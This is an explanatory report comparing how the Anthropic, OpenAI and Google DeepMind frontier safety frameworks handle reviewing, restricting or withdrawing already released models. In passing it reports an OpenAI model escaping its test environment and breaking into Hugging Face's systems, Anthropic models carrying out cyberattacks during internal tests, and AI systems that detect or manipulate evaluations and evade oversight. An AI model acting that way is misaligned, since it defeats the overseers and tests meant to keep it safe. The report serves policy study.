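# How frontier AI safety frameworks provide for restricting or withdrawing a released model

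## What the three frameworks are, and what de-deployment means

A frontier AI safety framework is a public document in which an AI developer sets out how it will judge the most severe risks from its models and what it will do to limit them. Frontier models are the most capable models of the day. The risks include a beginner building a biological weapon with a chatbot's help, or an AI system carrying out cyberattacks on its own. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has the Frontier Safety Framework.

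The companies built these frameworks mainly around the decision to release a model. A released model poses a different problem, because the company may learn something alarming about it when customers already depend on it. De-deployment means ending outside access to a released model because of its risks, whether for a few days or for good.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Days later, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish similar documents. Four more have joined since. Many of the later frameworks stem from the Seoul commitments. METR's survey, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), lists twelve companies that have published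 frameworks, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

### Test, threshold, safeguards

Before release, the company tests what the model can do in some dangerous field. In biology, testers may ask the model questions written by experts, or run a trial that measures how much better novices do at a task with the model's help. They then compare the results with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the company has said stronger protection is needed. If the model has reached the threshold, the company is supposed to have adequate safeguards in place before anyone outside can use it. Safeguards include training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering out dangerous answers, monitoring, checking who gets access, and securing the model against theft.

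OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete all the engineering work without human intervention once connected to laboratory equipment. OpenAI does not release a model at High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A model at Critical needs safeguards even during development.

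OpenAI went through this procedure publicly in the summer of 2026, when early evidence suggested that a model named Astra might meet the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company required monitoring from 7 August whenever Astra ran with tools, and it kept many of the model's training and testing jobs on hold until they met a higher security standard. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold, the first it had classified as Critical in cybersecurity, and set out stronger safeguards for release.

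Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) defines them as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody takes measures to reduce that risk. When a model reaches a relevant level, the company reviews a safety case, a detailed analysis showing how the company has reduced the risk to a manageable level, before launching the model externally. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels to detect less extreme risks sooner.

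Anthropic started from the same logic but has since moved some way from it. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, the first version of the policy matched each capability level with required safeguards, and Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put them in place in time. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

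Anthropic then rewrote the document. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still lists capability thresholds, but next to each one Anthropic now gives what it plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do. It does not promise to meet the industry standard alone. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on with weaker protections, the world could end up less safe. The more relevant change for released models is the Risk Report, which Anthropic commits to publishing every three to six months. Each report must cover all of Anthropic's publicly deployed models and explain whether the company thinks their benefits justify their risks.

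### Why a released model raises a separate question

A test before release evaluates one model on one date, with the methods the testers had at the time. The result can be wrong from the start or go out of date.

Testers have to draw an ability out of a model, and they can miss it if their technique is poor. In an October 2024 review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of many attempts. The company thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. In February 2026, it judged that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, fell short of the threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. In its current policy, Anthropic also warns that AI systems may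 become increasingly able to detect and manipulate the tests.

OpenAI had a much worse surprise in 2026, when one of its unreleased models got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, it had underestimated what the model could do. No customer was using the model, but a company that misjudges a model in its own laboratory could presumably also misjudge one it is about to release.

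Safeguards can also fail after release. A jailbreak is a prompt or trick that gets past a model's refusals and filters, and a popular model has many users who could look for one. Anthropic expects to keep its protections against chemical and biological misuse strong enough, but declines to guarantee this against "continually adaptive attackers". For more advanced models, it also plans to make its own staff better at finding jailbreaks than the outsiders in its bug bounty programmes, who earn rewards for reporting weaknesses. This goal suggests that internal testing does not yet catch every jailbreak.

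The third problem is that a model's abilities depend partly on what people connect it to. OpenAI found that Astra could discover and exploit unknown security flaws across many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". OpenAI's Critical threshold in biology also covers what a model can do once connected to laboratory equipment. So an unchanged model could be under a threshold at launch and over it a year later because someone had built better software around it. Anthropic allowed for something similar in the 2024 version of its policy, which called for a new assessment once six months' worth of improvements made after a model's initial training had accumulated.

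These problems probably call for different remedies. When a company finds a jailbreak, it knows what went wrong and can often block it with a better filter. An underestimated capability is harder to deal with because the company may not know which requests to block, so the case for switching the model off while it finds out is stronger.

### De-deployment and the steps that resemble it

A company might release a chatbot in March and discover in June that it can guide a beginner through making a nerve agent. Shutting off access for everyone outside the company would be de-deployment, even if the chatbot came back in August with better safeguards. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy provided for this step by name.

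The company might instead restrict the chatbot, leaving it running but narrowing what it does or who may use it. For example, it could block most questions about toxic chemicals or answer them only for vetted laboratories. Anthropic outlined a mild form of restriction in October 2024, when it planned to respond to a new jailbreak by patching the vulnerability and, if no patch was ready, by adjusting the model's prompting to reinforce its safety constraints in the meantime. Restriction can come close to de-deployment. If only a dozen approved institutions can use a model, the public has lost access to it, although some users outside the company still have it.

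Now suppose the dangerous ability came with an update in May. The company can then restore the March version, which is called a rollback. Customers lose the update but keep a working product, so a rollback disrupts them less than a shutdown would. It only helps if the older version is safer. If the company discovers that the ability has been present since March, it can only roll back to an older model altogether.

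Two years later, the company switches the chatbot off because a successor is better and cheaper to run. This is routine retirement, because the reason is commercial. It may look the same as de-deployment to a user who has lost access, but it is not evidence that a safety framework has worked.

A company can also stop a model before anyone outside the company has it. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over security concerns (Ha, 2026, *OpenAI scraps launch of latest model over security concerns*). On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a broader measure, a pause in the general release of new advanced models while safety and security measures catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). These decisions can substantially reduce a company's sales and damage its reputation. But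 they take nothing away from existing users, so they are weak evidence of whether the same company would withdraw a model that people were already paying for.

### Hosted models and downloadable weights

Whether a company can withdraw a model depends on where the model runs. Training produces a set of weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine how the model responds. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

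Users of a hosted model never receive its weights. They send requests to a data centre, where the model runs, and get back only the answer. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* distinguishes inference providers, which host and run a model, from deployers, which serve it to end users. One company can do both, or a developer can have a cloud partner run the model and sell access to it. Either way, someone in the chain controls every request and can filter it, send it to an older version or refuse it, so they can withdraw the model by no longer answering requests.

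If a partner runs the model, the developer needs the partner's cooperation to withdraw it, and the speed of the withdrawal may depend on their contract. Anthropic requires its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out its Responsible Scaling Policy, to review major contracts such as deployment partnerships for consistency with the policy.

Once a developer has posted a model's weights online, anyone can download them and pass them on. The developer can take down the download page and stop hosting the model itself, but it can't reach the existing copies. The filters and monitoring on its servers don't apply to those copies, and a skilled user can retrain the model to drop its refusals. Releasing weights is therefore close to irrevocable, so nearly all the protection has to come beforehand. OpenAI has released the weights of its gpt-oss models and Google those of its Gemma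 models, though both companies' main products are hosted models.

Theft would put a hosted model in the same position, since shutting down the official service does not affect a stolen copy. This is one reason these documents put so much emphasis on securing model weights. METR's survey found provisions on weight security in eleven of the twelve frameworks, and Anthropic's recommendations for chemical and biological risks treat theft of the weights as seriously as misuse through its products.

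### Which versions are in force

The companies revise their frameworks often enough that any statement about them needs a date. The table below draws on the changelog in Anthropic's policy, the list of versions on Google DeepMind's website, and the dates OpenAI gives. The last column shows the newest version each company is known to have published.

| Framework | Earlier versions | In force in December 2026 |
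|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | 1.0 (19 September 2023); 2.0 (15 October 2024); 2.1 (31 March 2025); 2.2 (14 May 2025); 3.0 (24 February 2026); 3.1 (2 April 2026); 3.2 (29 April 2026); 3.3 (26 May 2026) | 3.4 (8 July 2026) |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | First version (December 2023) | 2 (15 April 2025) |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | 1.0 (17 May 2024); 2.0 (4 February 2025); 3.0 (22 September 2025) | 3.1 (17 April 2026) |

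A model can remain in use after its developer replaces the version of the safety framework it was released under. Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 under version 2.2 of its framework in early February 2026 and replaced that version with 3.0 later that month.

OpenAI's framework is the least settled of the three. In May 2026, when it published a separate document on how it meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By 18 August, after the Hugging Face breach and the first findings about Astra, it had decided it needed something broader and announced that it would "evolve" the framework. Six weeks later, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its newer practices. As far as is known, it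 has not published a successor, so version 2, written more than a year before Astra, still applies to OpenAI's released models.

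## What makes a company re-examine a model already in use

A company has to re-examine a released model before it can restrict or withdraw it. Under the three frameworks, this can happen because a scheduled review is due, because the company has changed the model, or because new information has emerged about an unchanged model. The companies set out rules for their own changes in some detail. They commit to much less when new information concerns an unchanged model, although a jailbreak or an underestimated ability would usually come to light that way.

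### Reviews on a schedule

Anthropic is the only one of the three companies that reviews all its released models at fixed intervals. It started in 2023 with a three-month testing cycle. A year later, Anthropic admitted that its latest round of tests had finished three days late. It lengthened the cycle to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work.

Under version 2.2 of its policy, which applied until February 2026, Anthropic assessed models in two steps. Staff first made a quick check, "on both new and existing models, as needed", to see whether a model was notably more capable than the last one to undergo full testing. One sign was a fourfold rise in effective compute, which meant that the model did as well on the relevant tests as the older one would have done with four times the training computation, even if part of the gain came from better algorithms.

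The other sign was six months' worth of later improvements, such as fine-tuning (further training after the main run) or better prompts. Anthropic counted calendar months because it had no way to measure the improvements themselves. Of the two signs, this one mattered for released models, because their effective compute mostly stops rising when their main training ends. The Responsible Scaling Officer could also call for full testing at any time.

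Full testing required staff to work out the most likely routes to catastrophic misuse, then show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not get seriously useful results from a version of the model without its safety training. Staff also had to forecast how much the results would improve before the next round of testing. Anthropic wanted to finish the testing and make its decision "ideally" within about a month. If it could not show that the model was far enough below a threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed that threshold and bring in stronger safeguards. Once those were in place, the company had to reapprove them at least once a year.

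Version 3.4 has Risk Reports instead. Each report has a coverage date, no more than 30 days before publication. For every model that was public on that date, Anthropic sets out the test results, the safeguards and how well they work, and the remaining risk. It must also disclose any noteworthy case where its safeguards differed, even temporarily, from those described in the previous report.

This is an improvement in one way, since Anthropic can't leave out a model just because its abilities have not grown. But it no longer has to run new tests on an old model. It must give test results for each model, though no rule requires them to be recent, and it can analyse similar models together.

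Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives some idea of how much attention older models get. Its chapter on misalignment, the risk that models pursue goals their developers did not intend, centres on Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased successor called Model 2. The part on all other models runs to about a page. That may well be enough for an older model that is simply a weaker relative of Mythos 5, since an argument that Mythos 5 lacks a dangerous ability should also hold for the weaker model. The same reasoning would be less convincing for safeguards, because an older model may not have the newest ones.

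Still, a scheduled report can overturn an earlier verdict. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that the bioweapon filters were missing from contractor chats for eleven months, and that Anthropic downgraded its February judgement when it disclosed this in August. The February report had apparently missed the problem. According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), Anthropic also used the August report to raise its rating for the risk that models tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low". It cited recent incidents that included cyberattacks by three of its models during internal tests.

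Neither revision began because a customer misused a released model, but Anthropic would use the same process in that case. The process depends heavily on the company's candour. GovAI considers the reports valuable for transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) provides for one recurring assessment, which covers only models that reach its threshold for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches this threshold when it understands its own circumstances and gets around basic oversight so well that, without extra safeguards, the company cannot rule out that it will significantly undermine human control. Google then promises "periodic" assessments of the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with safeguards in place, but it gives no interval. It specifies a consequence only for its own internal use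 of the model, where it will add safeguards if the risk would otherwise be unacceptable.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not provide for recurring reviews of released models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both review the frameworks themselves at least once a year. Such a review could produce a new threshold that a released model already exceeds, but neither company commits to retesting released models when it changes a threshold.

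### Changes the company makes itself

OpenAI reassesses a model mainly in response to its own product decisions. It applies its framework to any new or updated deployment that might plausibly reach a capability threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report covers the risks. This internal document lists the ways a deployment could lead to severe harm, the protections against each, and the remaining risk.

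OpenAI reassesses a model already in use if the company changes the conditions of its use so much that the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. Its examples are letting customers fine-tune the model, releasing the weights and adding significant new features. OpenAI also assesses incremental updates that bring an unexpectedly large increase in capability, and distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate larger ones.

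The model then goes through automated tests, and the results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders that reviews evidence of risk and makes recommendations to top management. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a "deep dive", which might involve attacks by human experts or a study in a biology laboratory. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also judges whether the safeguards are good enough. It makes the final decision on whether the framework covers a doubtful case.

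These rules partly address the problem that a model's abilities depend on what people connect it to. Suppose OpenAI gave an existing model a tool for ordering laboratory supplies. The weights would be the same, but the new feature could make the old reports obsolete, and the model would then need another assessment. If a customer built and connected the same tool, this rule would probably not apply, because OpenAI would not have updated anything.

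OpenAI's rule for incremental updates is also somewhat circular. OpenAI has to assess an update in full if its capabilities have risen unexpectedly, but it needs some lighter test to find that out, and it does not explain what that test would be. For models that it fine-tunes or distils from one below the High threshold, it ordinarily expects to need no further safety measures unless it has reason to suspect a significant increase in capability.

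Google DeepMind has a more explicit procedure for deciding when to reassess a model. It does a full capability assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. For later versions, it checks for a "substantial modification". It requires another full assessment only if the new version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and the company believes this improvement could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks.

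Google DeepMind checks a model after a round of post-training, the further training that follows a model's main training run. Staff compare the new version's origin, size, data types and general benchmark scores with those of the last version that went through a full assessment. If the model has improved noticeably, they may also run lighter versions of the tests for dangerous capabilities to confirm that it is still below the thresholds. An update that makes a chatbot better at writing poetry would presumably not lead to a full assessment, but one that made it much better at finding software flaws could, because Google DeepMind may have approved the earlier version on the ground that it was poor at this.

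Google treats two versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same original training run. A heavily improved update can therefore count as an existing model, which gets a full assessment only if it meets both conditions, whereas a new frontier model gets one automatically. Because the second condition is based on the company's own belief, its effect depends heavily on how honestly and carefully staff apply it.

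Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds slightly below its Critical Capability Levels, to warn it when a model may reach a level before the next full assessment. When a model crosses an alert threshold, the company works out how close the model is to the level, analyses the risk and draws up a response plan, which usually consists mainly of safeguards. If the company finds the risk acceptable and the level still distant, it may instead change the alert threshold. This is sensible if the threshold was badly calibrated, but it also gives the company an easy way to avoid further alerts.

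Google describes the response plans as preparation for future models that reach a critical level. When a released model crosses an alert threshold, the alert therefore mostly helps Google prepare for that model's successor, and helps less with the released model itself.

Anthropic's current policy requires a risk analysis outside the regular reporting cycle in two cases, both involving new models. The company must publish one when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose main risks it has already analysed in public. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks, from misalignment or from automating research, than those it has analysed. The 30-day deadline is the only fixed one for an unscheduled risk analysis in the three current frameworks, and it applies to models that the public cannot yet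 use.

### News about a model that nobody has changed

Suppose the developer of the chatbot released in March has not changed it since. In June, an outside researcher finds a jailbreak that gets the chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent.

If the chatbot were Anthropic's, discovering the jailbreak would not trigger any analysis between Risk Reports. Neither rule for unscheduled analyses applies, because the model is already public and is no more capable than it was. If the jailbreak were discovered just after a report's coverage date, Anthropic could take 30 days to publish that report and another six months to publish the next. Nearly seven months could pass before it had to account for the jailbreak, although it is free to include recent events in the earlier report.

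Anthropic could fix the problem at once, and has good ways of hearing about such problems. It lists red-teaming (deliberate attacks on its own systems), bug bounties and threat intelligence among its standing protections against chemical and biological misuse. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026 the company met its goal of matching its bug bounty participants at finding jailbreaks. It had compared an automated system with the bounties it ran on its biological weapons filters between April and September.

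Evidence comes in all the time, but Anthropic has no rule about how serious a finding must be before someone has to reconsider the whole model, or how soon they must do it. The older policy came closer, with two requirements that are not in version 3.4. For models that needed its stronger safeguards, Anthropic had to show that it would find and fix jailbreaks quickly enough to prevent a meaningful increase in anyone's ability to cause catastrophic harm. It also had to review performance "on a reasonable cadence" and specify in advance what evidence would show that the system was operating within the accepted range of risk, which makes a later failure harder to explain away.

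Employees can also report possible breaches of the policy, which Anthropic promises to investigate promptly. Reporting could help if someone had switched off a filter that a Risk Report described as running. It would help less with the nerve agent jailbreak, since an attacker can defeat a filter that is working as described.

OpenAI has a one-sentence provision for this situation. If it finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards are not working as expected, OpenAI will "validate the information being received and review the sufficiency of our safeguards". A well-documented jailbreak would surely qualify as reasonable evidence. But OpenAI sets no deadline for the review, does not say who will carry it out and does not commit to any particular result.

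The rest of the framework helps fill some of the gaps. The Safety Advisory Group judges safeguards before release, so it would probably judge them again. "Sufficiency" also recalls the test that a model at the High threshold has to pass before release. If the review found the safeguards insufficient, the model would fail that test, but OpenAI wrote it as a condition for deployment and never states that a model must keep meeting it.

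A larger omission concerns capabilities. The sentence is about safeguards that fail, but a model that OpenAI has rated below High does not need the safeguards that come with that threshold. If the June discovery were that the chatbot had already been above the threshold at release, there might be no safeguard to review. OpenAI knows that its ratings can be too low. It treats any one-off test as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model can do in real use. It also says it watches for new techniques and will "reassess our evaluations as needed", but that is a promise to reassess the tests, which it could improve for the next model without rerunning them on the old one.

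Two other OpenAI provisions narrow the gap a little. The company has a fast-track procedure for risks that develop rapidly, and its compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, applies risk assessment to externally deployed models.

Of the three companies, only Google DeepMind ties what it learns after release to the argument that justified the release. Its assessments of residual risk, safety cases and safeguards "may be updated as a result of post-market monitoring", which includes information about incidents in the risk areas the company tracks. Material updates to a safety case "will be submitted" to the appropriate internal governance body for review. Google uses the same wording for misuse and misalignment.

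The word "may" means Google DeepMind would not strictly have to revise the chatbot's safety case, even if the jailbreak undermined it. The word "will" applies only once someone has decided on a material revision, which must then go to reviewers. Before release, a model cannot go out unless the same kind of body finds the residual risk acceptable. For a model already in use, Google says its process should detect changes that invalidate its risk assessment, but it does not say what happens after it detects one.

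Google DeepMind also tries to allow for later problems when it assesses residual risk before release. It may consider how likely the model's capabilities are to improve and how likely someone is to get round the safeguards. If it does this well, the assessment will already cover many later discoveries, and the company will not need to re-examine the model when they occur. But a company under commercial pressure could also treat a serious jailbreak as something it had already taken into account.

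Small discoveries can reasonably be kept out of any formal process, because a company that reassessed the whole model after every successful jailbreak would probably do little else. Anthropic's experience with its three-month cycle suggests that more frequent reviews can also be worse. A company could set a threshold of seriousness above which a named group must make a decision by a fixed date. None of the three companies has done so in its current framework.

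The table compares the provisions that can lead a company to re-examine a released model. It includes the superseded version of Anthropic's framework because that version was the most specific about retesting.

| Framework | Scheduled review | Event-driven review | Deadline | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (superseded) | New testing after six months of accumulated improvements; yearly re-approval of stronger safeguards | Fourfold rise in effective compute; decision of the Responsible Scaling Officer | Ideally about a month for full testing | Stronger safeguards if the company cannot show that the model is far enough below a threshold |
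| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Risk Report on all publicly deployed models every three to six months | Only for certain more capable or riskier new models | 30 days for riskier internal models; none for a new weakness in an old model | A published analysis; in Risk Reports, also a judgement on whether benefits justify risks |
| OpenAI, version 2 | None for released models | New or updated deployment; changed conditions of use; evidence that safeguards are failing | None | For changed deployments, tests and a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group; for failing safeguards, a check of the evidence and a review of their sufficiency |
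| Google, version 3.1 | "Periodic" risk assessments, only for models at the stealth threshold | Substantial modification; alert threshold; post-market monitoring | None | A full assessment after a substantial modification; a response plan after an alert; internal review of any material update to a safety case |

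## Which restrictions each framework names, from tighter filters to withdrawal

A company that finds a released model too risky has many options besides switching it off. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists them, based on how cybersecurity teams respond to incidents. It appeared days after Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. The list is useful for comparing the three companies' frameworks, each of which covers only part of it.

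### The range of possible responses

O'Brien and colleagues sort the options into five groups. A company can restrict who uses the model, by blocking people who have misused it or allowing only approved users. It can limit how much anyone uses the model, for instance by capping prompts per hour. It can weaken the model or remove features, by filtering its answers, stopping customers from fine-tuning it, or shortening its context window, the amount of text it can process at once. It can prohibit high-stakes uses or cut the model off from tools such as web browsing. Finally, it can shut the model down.

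Shutdown comes in several degrees. The company can take the model off the market, along with earlier versions if it can't tell whether they share the problem. It can cut the power to the machines that run the model, or destroy the model and its data. It can also impose a moratorium, which keeps the model off until an independent reviewer approves its return.

O'Brien and colleagues use invented incidents to show how a company might choose a restriction. In one, a company raises its limit on prompts, and users build AI agents that run a destabilisation campaign against a small country's government. The company knows which change made this possible, so it brings back a limit, exempting customers such as emergency services. It lifts the limit several months later, once it has identified the culprits and restricted them in other ways.

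In another incident, attackers use a leaked rival model to work out prompts that get past a company's filters, and they find new holes faster than the company can patch them. The company's model soon gives out dangerous information, including a process for developing airborne rabies. The company considers keeping the model available to approved customers but realises that the attackers could hack into the customers' accounts, so it withdraws the model from everyone.

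These cases differ mostly in how much the company knows. A narrow restriction works if the company knows what to restrict and can enforce it. In a third incident, a security team shuts down a misbehaving model partly because nobody yet knows why it is misbehaving.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest a low threshold for mild steps such as filtering and a high one for shutdown, because shutting down a model over a false alarm is expensive. This seems right when a filter can give the company time to respond, but it is less reassuring when the company has just learned that it misjudged the model, since it may not know what to filter for.

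### Why companies hesitate

Shutting down a model can break the products that customers have built on it. O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries this could cause serious economic harm or even deaths. Milder restrictions can also break products. For example, if a company shortened the context window, any application that sent prompts over the new limit would stop working.

Customers come to depend on a model more over time, so withdrawals soon after release are a poor guide to later ones. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because its output was toxic, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days because it produced false information. Hardly anyone had built anything on either by then. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw a model that thousands of other products rely on.

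The company loses revenue during the outage and perhaps some of its reputation. It may face legal claims if its contracts do not reserve the right to withdraw the model. Some customers will move to a competitor that may well be less careful, and they may not come back. Even measures that customers barely notice cost money. Constantin reports that the monitoring OpenAI introduced in summer 2026 added a computing overhead of about 20%.

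A company can reduce some of these costs in advance. O'Brien and colleagues recommend writing the right to restrict a model into contracts, keeping an older model ready as a substitute, offering refunds or credits, and telling customers beforehand that a restriction is possible. Whether a safety framework mentions withdrawal matters partly because customers who have read that a model might be withdrawn have more reason to build a backup.

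### Anthropic's first version: keep serving existing customers

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy covered the case of a released model that turned out to be more capable than its tests had shown. If the model could reach the level at which the tests were meant to give warning, Anthropic would stop supplying it to new customers, then check whether any existing use carried a serious enough risk to count as a safety emergency.

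Anthropic promised that in an emergency it would work quickly on "the minimum additional safeguards needed to allow responsible continued service to existing customers". It would also support the affected customers, conduct a detailed post-mortem and change the policy to prevent a recurrence. It mentioned de-deployment only to say that this "should not be necessary in the majority of deployment cases".

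This optimism rested on a safety buffer. Anthropic had designed its tests to give a warning slightly before a model reached the capability level it was worried about. It planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute and set the buffer at sixfold, so a model that had passed the warning point undetected might still be just below that level.

Suppose Anthropic had applied this rule to the chatbot that was released in March and found in June to be capable of guiding a beginner through making a nerve agent. New customers would have had to wait while Anthropic added filters, and existing customers would have kept their access. This would have protected businesses that rely on the chatbot, but it would have done little to stop someone who signed up in April and wanted to poison people.

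Elsewhere in version 1.0, published in 2023, Anthropic committed to documenting and testing emergency procedures. For its more dangerous models, these included the ability to restrict access in an extreme emergency it could not handle any other way. It also planned its finances around a possible pause in training or releasing more advanced models, but said that its partners would keep the models they already had.

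### The clause that promised de-deployment

In October 2024, Anthropic gave the subject its own section, 6.2, titled "Restrict Deployment and Further Scaling", which remained in place until February 2026. Its last form, in version 2.2, contained the clearest promise any of the three companies has made to withdraw a released model.

The section applied when Anthropic decided that a model needed the stronger safeguards of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) but could not put them in place immediately. This could happen to a released model, because Anthropic's routine checks also covered existing models. It could also happen to a model that already had the safeguards, if Anthropic could not show at their yearly re-approval that they met the standard.

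Anthropic would first try interim measures, which had to give the same level of assurance as the full standard but be quicker or simpler to set up. Its three examples for released models were blocking some of the model's responses, switching to a less capable model in one field, and making automated monitoring more sensitive. For the chatbot, Anthropic might have blocked questions about toxic chemicals or sent every chemistry question to an older, less capable model.

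The requirement of equal assurance was demanding. A company in a hurry can probably meet it only by blocking too much, refusing chemistry students who want homework help as well as people who want to make poison. Anthropic was supposed to give up usefulness in the meantime while keeping safety at the same level.

If no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic promised without further conditions to "de-deploy the model" and replace it with one below the threshold. Anthropic could bring the original model back once it met the ASL-3 deployment standard. Anthropic thought this would rarely be necessary, because interim measures were available.

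The rule was harsher for theft of a model's weights, which taking the model offline does not prevent. If Anthropic could not protect the weights to the required standard, even with interim measures such as moving them to an isolated network, it would delete them.

Elsewhere in version 2.2, Anthropic promised to develop procedures for severe jailbreaks and to run exercises to make sure it was ready to use them. As in 2023, the procedures included restricting access in emergencies that it could not otherwise deal with. This mattered for sudden problems, which might leave no time for a full assessment of the safeguards.

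The clause in version 2.2 was firmer than its 2023 predecessor, in which Anthropic promised to stop adding customers and hoped to keep serving existing ones. From version 2.2, a reader could work out the order of the steps, the condition for moving from one to the next, what customers would get in place of the model, and when the model could return.

It also had gaps. The ASL-3 deployment standard applied to only one threshold, the ability to help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not yet written the standard it expected to need for more advanced weapons work. It was still studying cyberattacks and had no threshold for them, so the clause would probably not have applied if it had discovered after release that a model was exceptionally good at hacking.

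The promise of a replacement would also have become harder to keep over time. As more of a company's models pass a threshold, the newest model still below that threshold gets older. A customer who lost a current model in 2024 might have found its predecessor tolerable, but a few years later the substitute might be so far behind that the customer would be affected almost as much as by a shutdown.

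### How the clause disappeared

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, has no equivalent of section 6.2 and no longer includes the promise to prepare and rehearse procedures for restricting access. In its changelog, Anthropic called the new version a "comprehensive rewrite" and did not list the removal separately.

The old clause applied when a model lacked its required safeguards. In version 3.0, Anthropic turned many of these safeguard requirements into recommendations for the whole industry, which it did not promise to meet on its own. This change led to the clause's removal, because there was no longer a fixed standard for a model to fail.

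Anthropic justified this by describing a collective-action problem, in which each developer's restraint achieves little unless the others join in. Under its earlier policy, it had promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It now argued that the total risk from all developers is what matters to society. It said that if careful companies stopped while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

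In 2023, Anthropic took nearly the opposite view. It measured the danger of its models against a world without other companies' language models, which it said was to avoid a "race to the bottom". It wrote that a catastrophic risk from another company's model did not make it acceptable for Anthropic's model to pose one.

The collective-action argument is stronger for a pause in development than for withdrawing a released model. A company that stops training falls further behind every month, while one that takes a single model offline for three weeks can keep training the next. It would lose money and some customers but probably remain among the leading developers.

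The argument is still somewhat persuasive for released models. If several companies sold chatbots that could help make a nerve agent, and Anthropic withdrew the one with the best filters, some users would move to chatbots with weaker filters, and the total risk could go up. O'Brien and colleagues had raised a similar concern about companies that restrict their models while less cautious rivals do not.

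The case is different if only one model poses the danger, because a jailbreak works only on that model or no rival has the same ability. Withdrawing the model would then remove a risk that other models don't pose. Anthropic could have kept the clause for such cases while relaxing its promises about development. It did not explain in version 3.0 why it gave up both.

Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, speaking for himself, discussed the wider change on the day of its release. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) expected some people to be upset that the company was moving away from "hard commitments" and from "binding ourselves to the mast". The second phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could not give in to the Sirens. A promise to withdraw a profitable model is a good example of the kind of commitment these critics would want to keep,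 because a company will be most tempted to break it when it applies.

Karnofsky replied that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepted that people could easily have got a different impression.

His reply fairly describes what Anthropic was free to do, but the exception in version 1.0 was narrow. Anthropic could imagine substantially loosening its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and only after consulting governments. Ordinary competition between companies was far from that. Even a promise that a company can revise has some value, because the company has to revise it publicly. Withdrawing the promise in a quiet month does a company much less harm than breaking it during an emergency.

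The change may also matter outside Anthropic. GovAI notes that these frameworks have served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. Lawmakers who borrow from company practice will now have one fewer example of a rule for withdrawing a model.

### What Anthropic's current version keeps

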